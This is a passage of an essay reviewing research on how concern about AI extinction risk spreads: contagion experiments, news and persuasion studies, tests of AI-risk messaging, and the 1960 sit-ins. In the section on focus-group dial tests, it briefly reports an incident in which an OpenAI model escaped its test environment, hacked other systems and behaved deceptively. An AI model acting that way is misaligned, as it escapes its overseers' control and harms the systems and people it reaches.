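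In *From Chatter to Action*, Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez (2018) also found that knowledge and action spread differently. They gave valuable information to some people in rural Uganda and traced where it went. The information spread by simple contagion, but the decision to act on it did not. This fits the idea that one friend is enough to make someone aware of a risk while action takes more, although the Honduran result has another possible explanation. If hearing from a friend persuades 10 percent of people that zinc helps but only 1 percent to get some, the practice will spread less than the knowledge even if friends never reinforce one another.

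### Does reinforcement grow with cost?

In theory, the more effort, money or embarrassment a behavior involves, the more a person needs to see others do it first. In 2010, Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for dieting or vaccination than for joining his forum. The table orders the experiments roughly by how demanding the behavior was, which is a matter of judgment.

| Behavior | Cost to the person | Evidence that several friends reinforce one another |
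|---|---|---|
| Liking and commenting (Facebook) | Seconds | Not a test of it |
| Sharing a hashtag (Twitter) | Seconds, in public | A complex model fits better, but without randomization |
| Redeeming a coupon (Lee and colleagues) | Minutes, in private | Two friends had three times the effect of independent chances |
| Joining a health forum (Centola) | Minutes | Clustered networks reached 54 percent of people, random ones 38 |
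| Voting (Bond and colleagues) | Perhaps an hour, once | Not a test of it; close friends had nearly all the influence |
| Changing a health practice (Airoldi and Christakis) | Months of effort | Indirect; practices spread less than knowledge |

The clearest reinforcement appears in the use of a coupon, which takes little effort and can hardly have embarrassed anybody, so the difficulty or embarrassment of adopting a behavior cannot be the only source of reinforcement. Perhaps a second friend with a coupon code makes it look more like a good offer than a sales pitch, but the experiment gives no way to check. Nobody has randomized the number of adopting friends for behaviors that are much harder or more embarrassing to adopt, so these experiments do not show whether reinforcement is stronger for them.

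Voting provides the best evidence from a single experiment of how the effort an action takes affects friends' influence. Ordinary Facebook friends could get people to click a button announcing that they had voted, but only close friends could get them to the polls. This finding is about the strength of ties, which is separate from their number. Someone might act only if prompted by one very close friend, or by three moderately close ones, and each case calls for a different kind of recruiting.

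Two studies outside the table bear on more demanding acts. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) report a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi that varied which farmers first learned a new technique, pit planting. The results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt it. According to a review by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, uptake was 56 percent more likely where a complex contagion model had guided the choice of the first farmers. The three experiments in *Complex Contagions in Charitable Donations* varied whether and where people's peers gave money. The effect of each additional donor did not steadily shrink, as it would in a simple contagion, and the researchers could steer gifts toward an otherwise unpopular charity. Both results lean toward the theory of complex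 contagion, but neither gives a measure of reinforcement comparable to the coupon's factor of three, so they cannot show whether farming or giving needs more reinforcement than the coupon did.

### Petitions, groups and careers

Signing a petition about AI takes about as long as redeeming a coupon, but it attaches the signer's name to an opinion. It is probably most like clicking "I Voted", which ordinary friends could influence, with some of the risk of embarrassment of a political hashtag. Seeing an acquaintance share the petition may be enough to get many people who already agree with it to sign. For people who find it slightly absurd, having several friends who have signed should matter more. The charity experiments are a better guide to this second group, because people in them gave to a cause that few others supported.

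Joining a local group is more like registering for Centola's forum, because the group needs members who come back. On the forum, people who had heard from two or three buddies returned more than twice as often as those who had heard from one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was not randomized and a forum of strangers requires much less commitment than a weekly meeting. The voting experiments are a closer match for attending a single protest. Voting and protesting both take an hour or more and happen on a fixed day, and one more person makes almost no difference to the outcome of either. If protest works like voting, the friend who asks the Londoner to go is much more likely to get her there than the hundred acquaintances who post about it.

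Nobody has run an experiment on anything like a change of career. The new farming and health practices are closest in the time and effort they demand, but their benefits go largely to the household that adopts them. Someone who leaves a good job to work on AI safety makes the sacrifice herself, while nearly all the benefit, if there is any, goes to other people. Ferrali, Grossman and colleagues (2018), in *Peer effects and externalities in technology adoption*, argue from a mathematical model that innovations that mostly benefit others spread less easily through friends than farming practices do. In an observational study of a mobile reporting platform in sixteen Ugandan villages, they found that friends influenced one another in some villages but not in others. A programmer also cannot tell from a friend's new job whether it has made AI any safer, the way a farmer can judge a new method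 by a neighbor's harvest after one season.

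## Experiments on news coverage and conversation

Facebook's plain reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 elections had no detectable effect on turnout. This is weak evidence that broadcasts do little without friends' involvement, because the reminder contained no new information. A news report or opinion article can give readers a fact or argument they have not seen before. Several groups of researchers have tested such messages, and the conversations that follow them, in experiments on taxes, immigration and elections.

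### What a news story sets off

The effect of news is hard to measure because outlets write about what their readers already care about. If coverage of AI and worry about AI rise together, either could be causing the other. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White solved this problem by persuading outlets to let them randomize when certain articles would appear.

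In each experiment, two to five outlets, most of them small, agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted the Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

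On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts by 19 percent, or about 4,400. The effect then shrank and was gone by the sixth day. Over the week the articles added about 13,000 posts, equal to 63 percent of an average day's volume or 10 percent of an average week's. Part of the increase came from more people posting. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did users with high and low influence on Twitter.

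The evidence on opinion is weaker. The balance of views in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position of the articles, but King and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether any individual changed their mind. For example, if a normal week has 1,000 posts, split evenly between the two sides, and the articles prompt another 104, of which 77 agree with the articles, the share in agreement rises from 50 percent to 52.3 even if the original 1,000 don't change. The whole shift could come from people who already agreed and now had a reason to post.

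If concern about AI is a complex contagion, meaning people tend to adopt it only after several of their contacts have, getting people to speak up could still matter. A news story that prompts people who were already worried but silent to post may show someone that a second or third friend is worried, even if the story persuaded no readers.

The researchers chose quiet weeks, and large outlets may have far larger effects than small ones. After a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, posts about water quality jumped by more than 300 percent in a day, although nobody had randomized the date of that story. The warnings about AI in September 2026 appeared in many outlets within a short time, so 19 percent is a poor guide to how much discussion they caused.

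### When messages change opinions

Political campaigns offer the largest body of experiments on persuasion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine new ones. Most of these compared voters whom a campaign had contacted by mail, phone, advertisement or home visit with similar voters whom it had randomly chosen not to contact. The table gives the average effect on a candidate's or proposal's share of the vote among the people contacted in the 40 earlier experiments.

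| Type of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

In the last two months of a general election, the best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 voters it contacts. The nine new experiments all used door-to-door canvassing, and their average effect was also zero. One exception came when a campaign had first run experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

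Newspaper opinion pieces seem to do much better. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, asked 3,571 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to read one of five published articles or none. All five took libertarian positions, such as supporting a flat income tax or defending Wall Street. The researchers also ran a version with four of the articles on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals.

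Reading an article took the first group two to four minutes. It moved their answers on the article's subject by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale and left their views on other subjects almost unchanged. The later *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the average effect as 0.28 standard deviations for the professionals and 0.52 for the public, which would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 70th percentile. Among the public, about half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly shrunk further after thirty. Democrats moved less than Republicans, but in the same direction. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato also employed four of the articles' writers and paid the participants, though it had agreed to publication whatever the results.

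Two or three minutes of reading had a much larger effect than a campaign's visit partly because Coppock and colleagues paid people to read. In ordinary life most readers skip most articles. If 5 percent of a newspaper's readers open an article that moves them by 0.52 standard deviations, the average effect over all its readers is 0.026, which few surveys could detect. Coppock and colleagues describe an earlier study in which newspaper articles had large effects on some attitudes in a laboratory but changed only one of 17 outcomes in the field, about what chance alone would produce.

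Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the canvassers spoke to voters face to face. Kalla and Broockman argue that general elections are a special case because the ballot shows each candidate's party. Most voters can choose by that label alone, and by election day they have heard anything else they care to know. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label, although the estimate for primaries is very imprecise.

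Opponents' messages also matter, but apparently less. Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures were hard fought, so voters heard from both sides, and some changed their minds anyway. Competition may explain why early persuasion in general elections faded. A voter gives an argument more weight in June, when nobody is answering it, than in October. People who read the opinion pieces saw one side just before answering questions, which would help explain why half the effect was gone ten days later.

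How much people already know probably matters too. Few of the paid readers are likely to have had a settled view on how the government should fund Amtrak, the passenger railroad. The article with the smallest effect on the public questioned the alarm about climate change, a subject on which many Americans have firm opinions. The professionals, who had presumably met more of the arguments before, changed their views less than the public did on every subject, and much less on veterans' health care.

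A warning about AI catastrophe is more like the Amtrak article than a leaflet for a presidential candidate, as long as the warning is new to the reader and the parties have not taken clear sides. But each wave of coverage makes the argument more familiar, and politicians who respond to it give voters a party position to follow. An article that persuades many readers in the first month may therefore persuade few two years later, even if its case has become stronger.

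### Ten minutes at the door

Certain kinds of conversation with canvassers can change opinions on a divisive subject. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied conversations of about ten minutes with 501 voters in South Florida. The canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. Voters' prejudice fell for at least three months. *Science* had retracted an earlier experiment by other researchers that reported a similar result, because its data were falsified, so the 2016 study was important as a test of the idea with real data.

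Any part of such a conversation might have produced the effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) tested one part, the exchange of stories, in Tennessee and California, where canvassers talked to voters about immigrants living in the country illegally. They randomly assigned voters to one of three visits. In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more generous policies. The canvasser also told a story about an immigrant, asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, and listened to the answers without judging. The short version kept the arguments but left out the exchange of stories. The third visit, used for comparison, was a one-minute chat about something else.

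The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full version made voters more favorable to immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys taken from four days to several months later. The share of generous policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. The effect lasted even while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants during the 2018 midterm campaign.

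The door-to-door conversations had a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile. This estimate includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk. About 70 percent completed the full conversation, so if the others were unaffected, the effect on those who finished was about 0.11 standard deviations. That is still less than half of the opinion pieces' effect on the public after a month, but the two are hard to compare directly because paid readers learning about Amtrak are easier to persuade than strangers at the door who dislike illegal immigration.

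The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one five, so some of the difference between their effects may come from the additional time or attention. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated three ways of using stories in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* and found the best support for perspective-getting, in which a person hears about the experiences of someone from the other group. *Listen for a change?*, a 2025 field experiment, examined the role of listening. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, good listening improved the connection between the two people but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

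Facts can help in this kind of persuasion. *When hearts meet minds* (2025) reports that information about refugees and perspective-getting exercises have complementary effects. But the doorstep results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to spread concern about AI by repeating arguments to people who have already rejected them.

It is less clear what would replace the arguments. The successful stories are about a person who has suffered something, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The closest equivalent may be a story from someone who left a job at an AI company out of fear, as Jacob Coxon did. Such a story could make the speaker seem sincere, but the listener would still have to accept a claim about the future. People don't have to accept such a claim to become less prejudiced, so the experiments can't show whether stories would work as well for concern about AI.

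### When viewers talk to people who did not watch

The canvassers were strangers following a script, whereas the two-step flow hypothesis is about people passing news on to their friends. In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017) tested how partisan news spreads through conversation. Some participants watched partisan news and then discussed it with others who had not. The coverage influenced those who had not seen it, through what the viewers told them. The effect depended on whether a discussion group contained supporters of one party or of both.

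Estimates of the influence of a program with a small audience should therefore include the people its viewers talk to. Suppose 2 people in 100 watch a report on AI risk, each discusses it with three people who didn't, and the discussion changes those people's views half as much as watching would have. Together, the six people who only discussed the report change as much as three viewers would, so most of the report's effect is on people who never saw it. A researcher who compared the viewers with the people they talked to would find only half the true effect of watching, because the discussion had changed the second group's views too.

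The experiment supports the second step of the hypothesis, from viewers to others, more than it supports the first. Opinion leaders choose to follow the news, but here the experimenter decided who watched, and some of those people might never have watched otherwise. The arranged discussion also guaranteed that AI came up, whereas at home a viewer may not mention it for fear of seeming odd. Because people talked in groups, the result can't show whether one well-informed friend would have been enough.

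Some information also gets lost when people pass on news. In experiments that the political scientist Taylor Carlson described for LSE (2019), participants read a Reuters article about the American economy in President Trump's first months in office and summarized it for someone else. Carlson then gave a new, nationally representative sample either the article or one of the summaries. People who read a summary learned less on average than those who read the article. A friend talking about AI risk might say "an AI researcher thinks we're all going to die" and leave out that the researcher put the chance at a little over 10 percent. The listener may end up more frightened and less well informed than someone who read the original news story.

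Other results count against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the media influence most people only through opinion leaders. The paid readers changed their minds with nobody to interpret the articles for them, and the general public changed their views more than the professionals did. In King and colleagues' experiments, Twitter users with little influence responded to the coverage about as much as influential users. The Twitter result is weaker evidence, because a family's opinion leader may have no Twitter followers, and users with few followers may have been reacting to other people's posts.

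King and colleagues allowed for that possibility. In their account, a news article can lead someone to post directly, or lead one person to post and another to reply. They measured the two routes together, because they randomized the news for the whole country and counted all the posts that followed. So even the best experiment on broadcasts includes some influence between people, and the friends in Druckman and colleagues' discussions were passing on content that began as a broadcast.

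It therefore makes more sense to ask what the media and friends add to each other than to treat a belief as coming from only one of them. News can introduce a claim to people who have no friend to tell them about it, and give those who already believe it an occasion to talk. A friend can get the attention of someone who would have skipped the article. If the Londoner starts to worry after her friend mentions Hubinger's estimate, she will probably tell a pollster that a friend convinced her, and a study comparing readers of the article with non-readers would count her as someone the news never reached.

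## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Since late 2022, campaigners, students and academics have tested how articles, videos and headlines about AI catastrophe affect people's opinions. Most of these studies are small, and several come from people who want the public to worry more. Some only surveyed people before and after they saw the material, while others also surveyed a randomly chosen group who saw nothing or something else.

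### News stories, before and after

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of threats to human survival, recruited 500 Dutch and American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It divided them into ten groups of 50 and showed each group a news article or a video. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 percent beforehand and 20.3 percent afterwards. Videos had more effect than articles.

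The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose by 11 points after a *Time* essay in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development, and by about 4 points after a Fox News article. Support for a six-month pause in training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rose from 24 to 39 percent of participants.

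The group suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News, whose items did worst on most measures. But only 50 people saw each item. After seeing *The Economist*'s item, 52 percent ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, compared with 48 percent after CNN's, a difference of two people. The Fox News video raised estimates of the risk about as much as *The Economist*'s item did, and a second *Time* essay did no better than the Fox News article. A reader of the results pointed out that Prolific's users lean liberal, so a more conservative sample might have trusted different outlets.

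Neither round had a comparison group. People who have just watched a warning about extinction can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it out of politeness. The same problem affects a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked how the text had changed their concern. After about three minutes of reading, 79 percent said they were more concerned, but they were judging their own change of mind, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives.

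### An argument about music

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked about 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each participant then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a probability again. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was included for comparison. It had the same introduction, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

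Of the 500 participants, about 65 percent gave the same probability both times, 20 percent (roughly 100 people) raised theirs and 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, but the evidence that they had any effect is weak. If each of the 175 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would have come up about 7 percent of the time. Two of the real arguments did worse than the one about music, which participants rated the third most compelling of the eleven. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

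The Existential Risk Observatory's average rise of almost 7 points is about five times as large as the one AI Impacts found. This may be because the Observatory's participants saw whole articles and videos, often linked to a well-known scientist or a familiar news outlet, while AI Impacts used short anonymous text. The longer articles in the Observatory's tests tended to have larger effects, which fits this explanation.

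In a first round with 40 people, AI Impacts presented each argument with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. People who hear about AI risk from the news or from friends will usually hear objections too, so studies that present only the warning probably overstate its effect.

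The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5 percent. One reader suggested that this number lowered participants' estimates, which had started at 24 percent on average, with a median of 11. If that is right, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent might reassure some people, even though the headlines presented it as alarming.

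### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction from AI distract from harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

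A handful of catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was no longer clearly different from zero once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. This is the study's best evidence that messages about catastrophe distract people from present harms, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

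These results weigh against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They don't show whether the same is true of institutions. Newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff, so talk of extinction could still crowd out their attention to other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this possibility in a review of the debate.

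The control group read nothing, so the cause of the rise is also somewhat uncertain. Reading any news about AI might have made it seem more powerful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, had a stricter design. Some participants read a passage about the dangers of advanced technology, while the comparison group read a *Wired* article about AI that left out existential risk.

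The tone of a warning may matter as well. A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results under the name Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the dangers raised people's sense of the risk and their support for a pause in AI development the most. About 9 percent of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the article that moved from fear to hope, but the differences among the three could be due to chance.

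Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect. Johanna tested only one article for each tone, so other features of the texts may explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things at once.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had gathered objections beforehand and raised them while questioning Soares for about 35 minutes. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

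*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyzes the answers of the 89 attendees who chose to take the same anonymous survey both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges.

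The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range before the event to the 60 to 80 percent range afterwards. Kestin and Soares count these ranges as 50 and 70 percent. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median could move only by a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it.

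The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share who agreed rose from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent, or eleven people. Almost everyone already agreed before the event, so it could mainly make them agree more strongly. The share who were very or completely confident in their probabilities also rose, from 17 to 28 percent.

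The participants who said they knew least about the subject changed most, as the table shows. The table leaves out one participant who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
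| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

This pattern makes sense if the arguments themselves changed people's minds, since the experts had presumably heard them already. It also matches the experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, in which professionals changed their views less than the general public. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had learned a lot may have realized how little they knew before, and people who had learned nothing new may have felt more expert. That would produce some of the same pattern.

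The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before anyone spoke, their estimate was already ten times the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in 2023 when answering a similar question. The results therefore describe people who already took the subject seriously, and people who find the idea absurd probably stayed home.

Forty attendees took only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were bored or unconvinced. If none of the forty changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 among those who took both.

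There was no comparison group. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. People who answer carelessly should move in each direction about equally often, as they nearly did in the AI Impacts test. It is harder to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who believes that AI may kill everyone, and they may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. If another randomly chosen audience had heard an equally good speaker argue that AI is safe, and its estimates had fallen by as much, the most likely explanation would be that people move toward the view they heard last.

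The second survey took place the same evening. In the experiment on opinion pieces, about half of the effect had faded after ten days. If the same happened here, the average estimate would settle at about 54 percent, 3 points above where it began. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree. They were also on stage, one of them to present his own book.

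### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people, unlike the Harvard audience, are not willing to hear about extinction for an hour, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for organizations that try to influence public opinion and policy on AI. They think the risk of extinction is real, and their disagreement with campaigners like Soares is about tactics.

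Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives. Parents can imagine a chatbot harming their child more easily than an AI takeover, which no one has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" stayed low for years despite prominent warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the news covered the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

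An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

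This method measures only how messages compare with one another. If a message about jobs would lead 30 percent of people to sign a petition, a message about extinction would rank lower whether it persuaded 28 percent or 1 percent, and that difference would matter to a campaigner. People were also predicting their own behavior, and the music argument shows how little their ratings of a message may mean.

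Average ratings can hide a minority whom a message would move to act. Suppose a message about jobs mildly appeals to 600 people in 1,000 and none of them acts, while a message about extinction puts off most people but leads 5 to join a campaign. The first message would score higher in a survey. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger did move the people in the existing AI safety community, and suggest that these people are unusual. They probably are, but movements usually begin with unusual people. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

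The other experiments contradict part of the psychological argument. If most people dismissed reminders of death, extinction headlines should not have raised the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's study, and the frightening article in Johanna's study should not have raised readers' sense of the risk more than the hopeful one did. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The frightening article's lower credibility gives the mechanisms some support, but it wasn't enough to cancel the article's effect on readers' sense of the risk.

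The argument is stronger for importance than for belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 27 percent of American voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. None of the experiments in this section has shown that an extinction message moves AI up a voter's list of problems. The Existential Risk Observatory's ranking comes closest, but it covers only possible causes of extinction, so someone can move AI to the top of it and still care more about rent.

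There is some evidence that messages about jobs can influence political choices. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled survey experiments on over a thousand short videos. Videos about AI that attacked corporations and billionaires and promised guaranteed work increased support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. The firm did not report on extinction messages, and voting for a party that promises to protect jobs is very different from wanting limits on advanced AI.

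Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits. They acknowledge that the result might only be age limits for chatbots.

Campaigners can also use both kinds of message in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in July and August 2026 in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. The first-round script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

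Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The second script covered jobs, children and privacy first, then the incident, and finally catastrophic risks. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, now took these risks much more seriously.

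If this result holds up, it weakens the case against talking about loss of control, but not the case for concrete examples. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such dangers had no precedent in human experience. Telling people about a machine that has already escaped gives them a precedent. However, the evidence is weak because the firm used focus groups, did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and changed other things between rounds, such as adding an admission to the second script that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

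The story of the escape reminded participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps partly because of that admission, but they did not dismiss the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that Hollywood images make the subject seem unserious. In an older experiment with a representative American sample, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found that pictures, including some of menacing movie AIs, did not change opinion by themselves. But people who read text describing AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read text describing it as a Pandora's box.

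### Behavior, duration and friends

None of these studies reports what people did after reading a message. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory asked its participants how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to vote in a referendum on pausing AI development. The average rose by 1.5 points after the most effective items and by 0.1 after the Fox News article. In Johanna's study, readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring behavior, since their outcomes included signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives results only for the ratings of risks and benefits.

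None of the researchers reported going back to the same people later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research on other subjects in which about half of such effects persisted. The effect of news about AI may fade more slowly, because new stories keep reminding people of the danger, or faster, because the danger has no visible effect on daily life.

All the messages came from strangers, either directly or through a news outlet, and no experiment varied how many people a participant heard from. The experiments therefore cannot show whether concern about AI spreads by simple or complex contagion, or whether a friend's warning does more than a journalist's. Johanna's question about conversations concerns the next step, in which a reader tells somebody else, but the study ended before anyone could have done so. Wilson could have made a rough comparison, since 20 of the participants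 had received the request from someone they knew and 80 had come through Prolific, but reported the two groups together.

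## The 1960 sit-ins: news, organizations and friends compared

The experiments on messages about AI ended before any participant could march or join a group. Records of past protests show who acted, where and when, but nobody was randomly assigned to hear the news or have a friend involved. Sociologists have had to separate the effects of news, organizations and friends in other ways, and they have done so most directly for the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960.

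On February 1, 1960, four Black freshmen sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to move until it closed. About twenty fellow students joined them the next day, according to Picturing Black History's *The Rise of the Student Sit-In Movement*. Students in other North Carolina cities followed a week later, and by mid-April there had been sit-ins in 66 cities, in every Southern state except Mississippi. Students in Oklahoma City had held sit-ins in 1958 and won service at several lunch counters, but their example did not spread across the South.

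Sociologists have long disagreed about why the 1960 sit-ins spread. Aldon Morris gave most of the credit to existing organizations, especially a network of activist churches. Others thought students had copied one another with little direction from anybody. Both sides had mostly studied cities with sit-ins, which can make the evidence for Morris look stronger than it is. Sixty of the 66 cities with sit-ins had at least one civil rights organization, but so did many cities without them. The NAACP, the largest of these organizations, had branches in 206 Southern cities, and at least 146 of those cities had no sit-in that spring.

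### A chance for every city on every day

Andrews and Biggs (2006), in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, studied 334 Southern cities with at least 10,000 residents, of whom at least 1,000 were Black, including cities that had no sit-ins. For every day from February 1 to April 14 except Sundays, they estimated the chance that a city with no sit-in so far would have its first. The data covered 18,990 city-days and 66 first sit-ins, or about one per 290 city-days. Only one city had desegregated its lunch counters by April 14, so students elsewhere were not copying a method that had already succeeded.

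Organizations were fairly easy to measure, because their records show where they had chapters before the sit-ins began. The effects of friends and news were harder to separate. A student is more likely to have friends in the next town than in a distant one, and more likely to read about the next town in the local paper, so either channel would make a nearby sit-in more influential.

To separate them, Andrews and Biggs looked for links that did not depend on distance alone. They used college athletics as a proxy for friendship. Black colleges belonged to seven athletic associations, and colleges in the same association regularly sent teams to each other's campuses, so their students were more likely to know one another. For news, they counted two cities as linked if a daily paper from one reached more than 5 percent of households in the other's county. The two Charlotte papers, for example,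 reached more than a dozen cities, up to 112 miles away. They then tested whether a sit-in in one city made another more likely in linked cities over the next three days, beyond the effect of distance.

The table gives the main results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds are three times as high, and because these events are rare, the chance is also about three times as high. The last column gives plausible ranges calculated from the standard errors.

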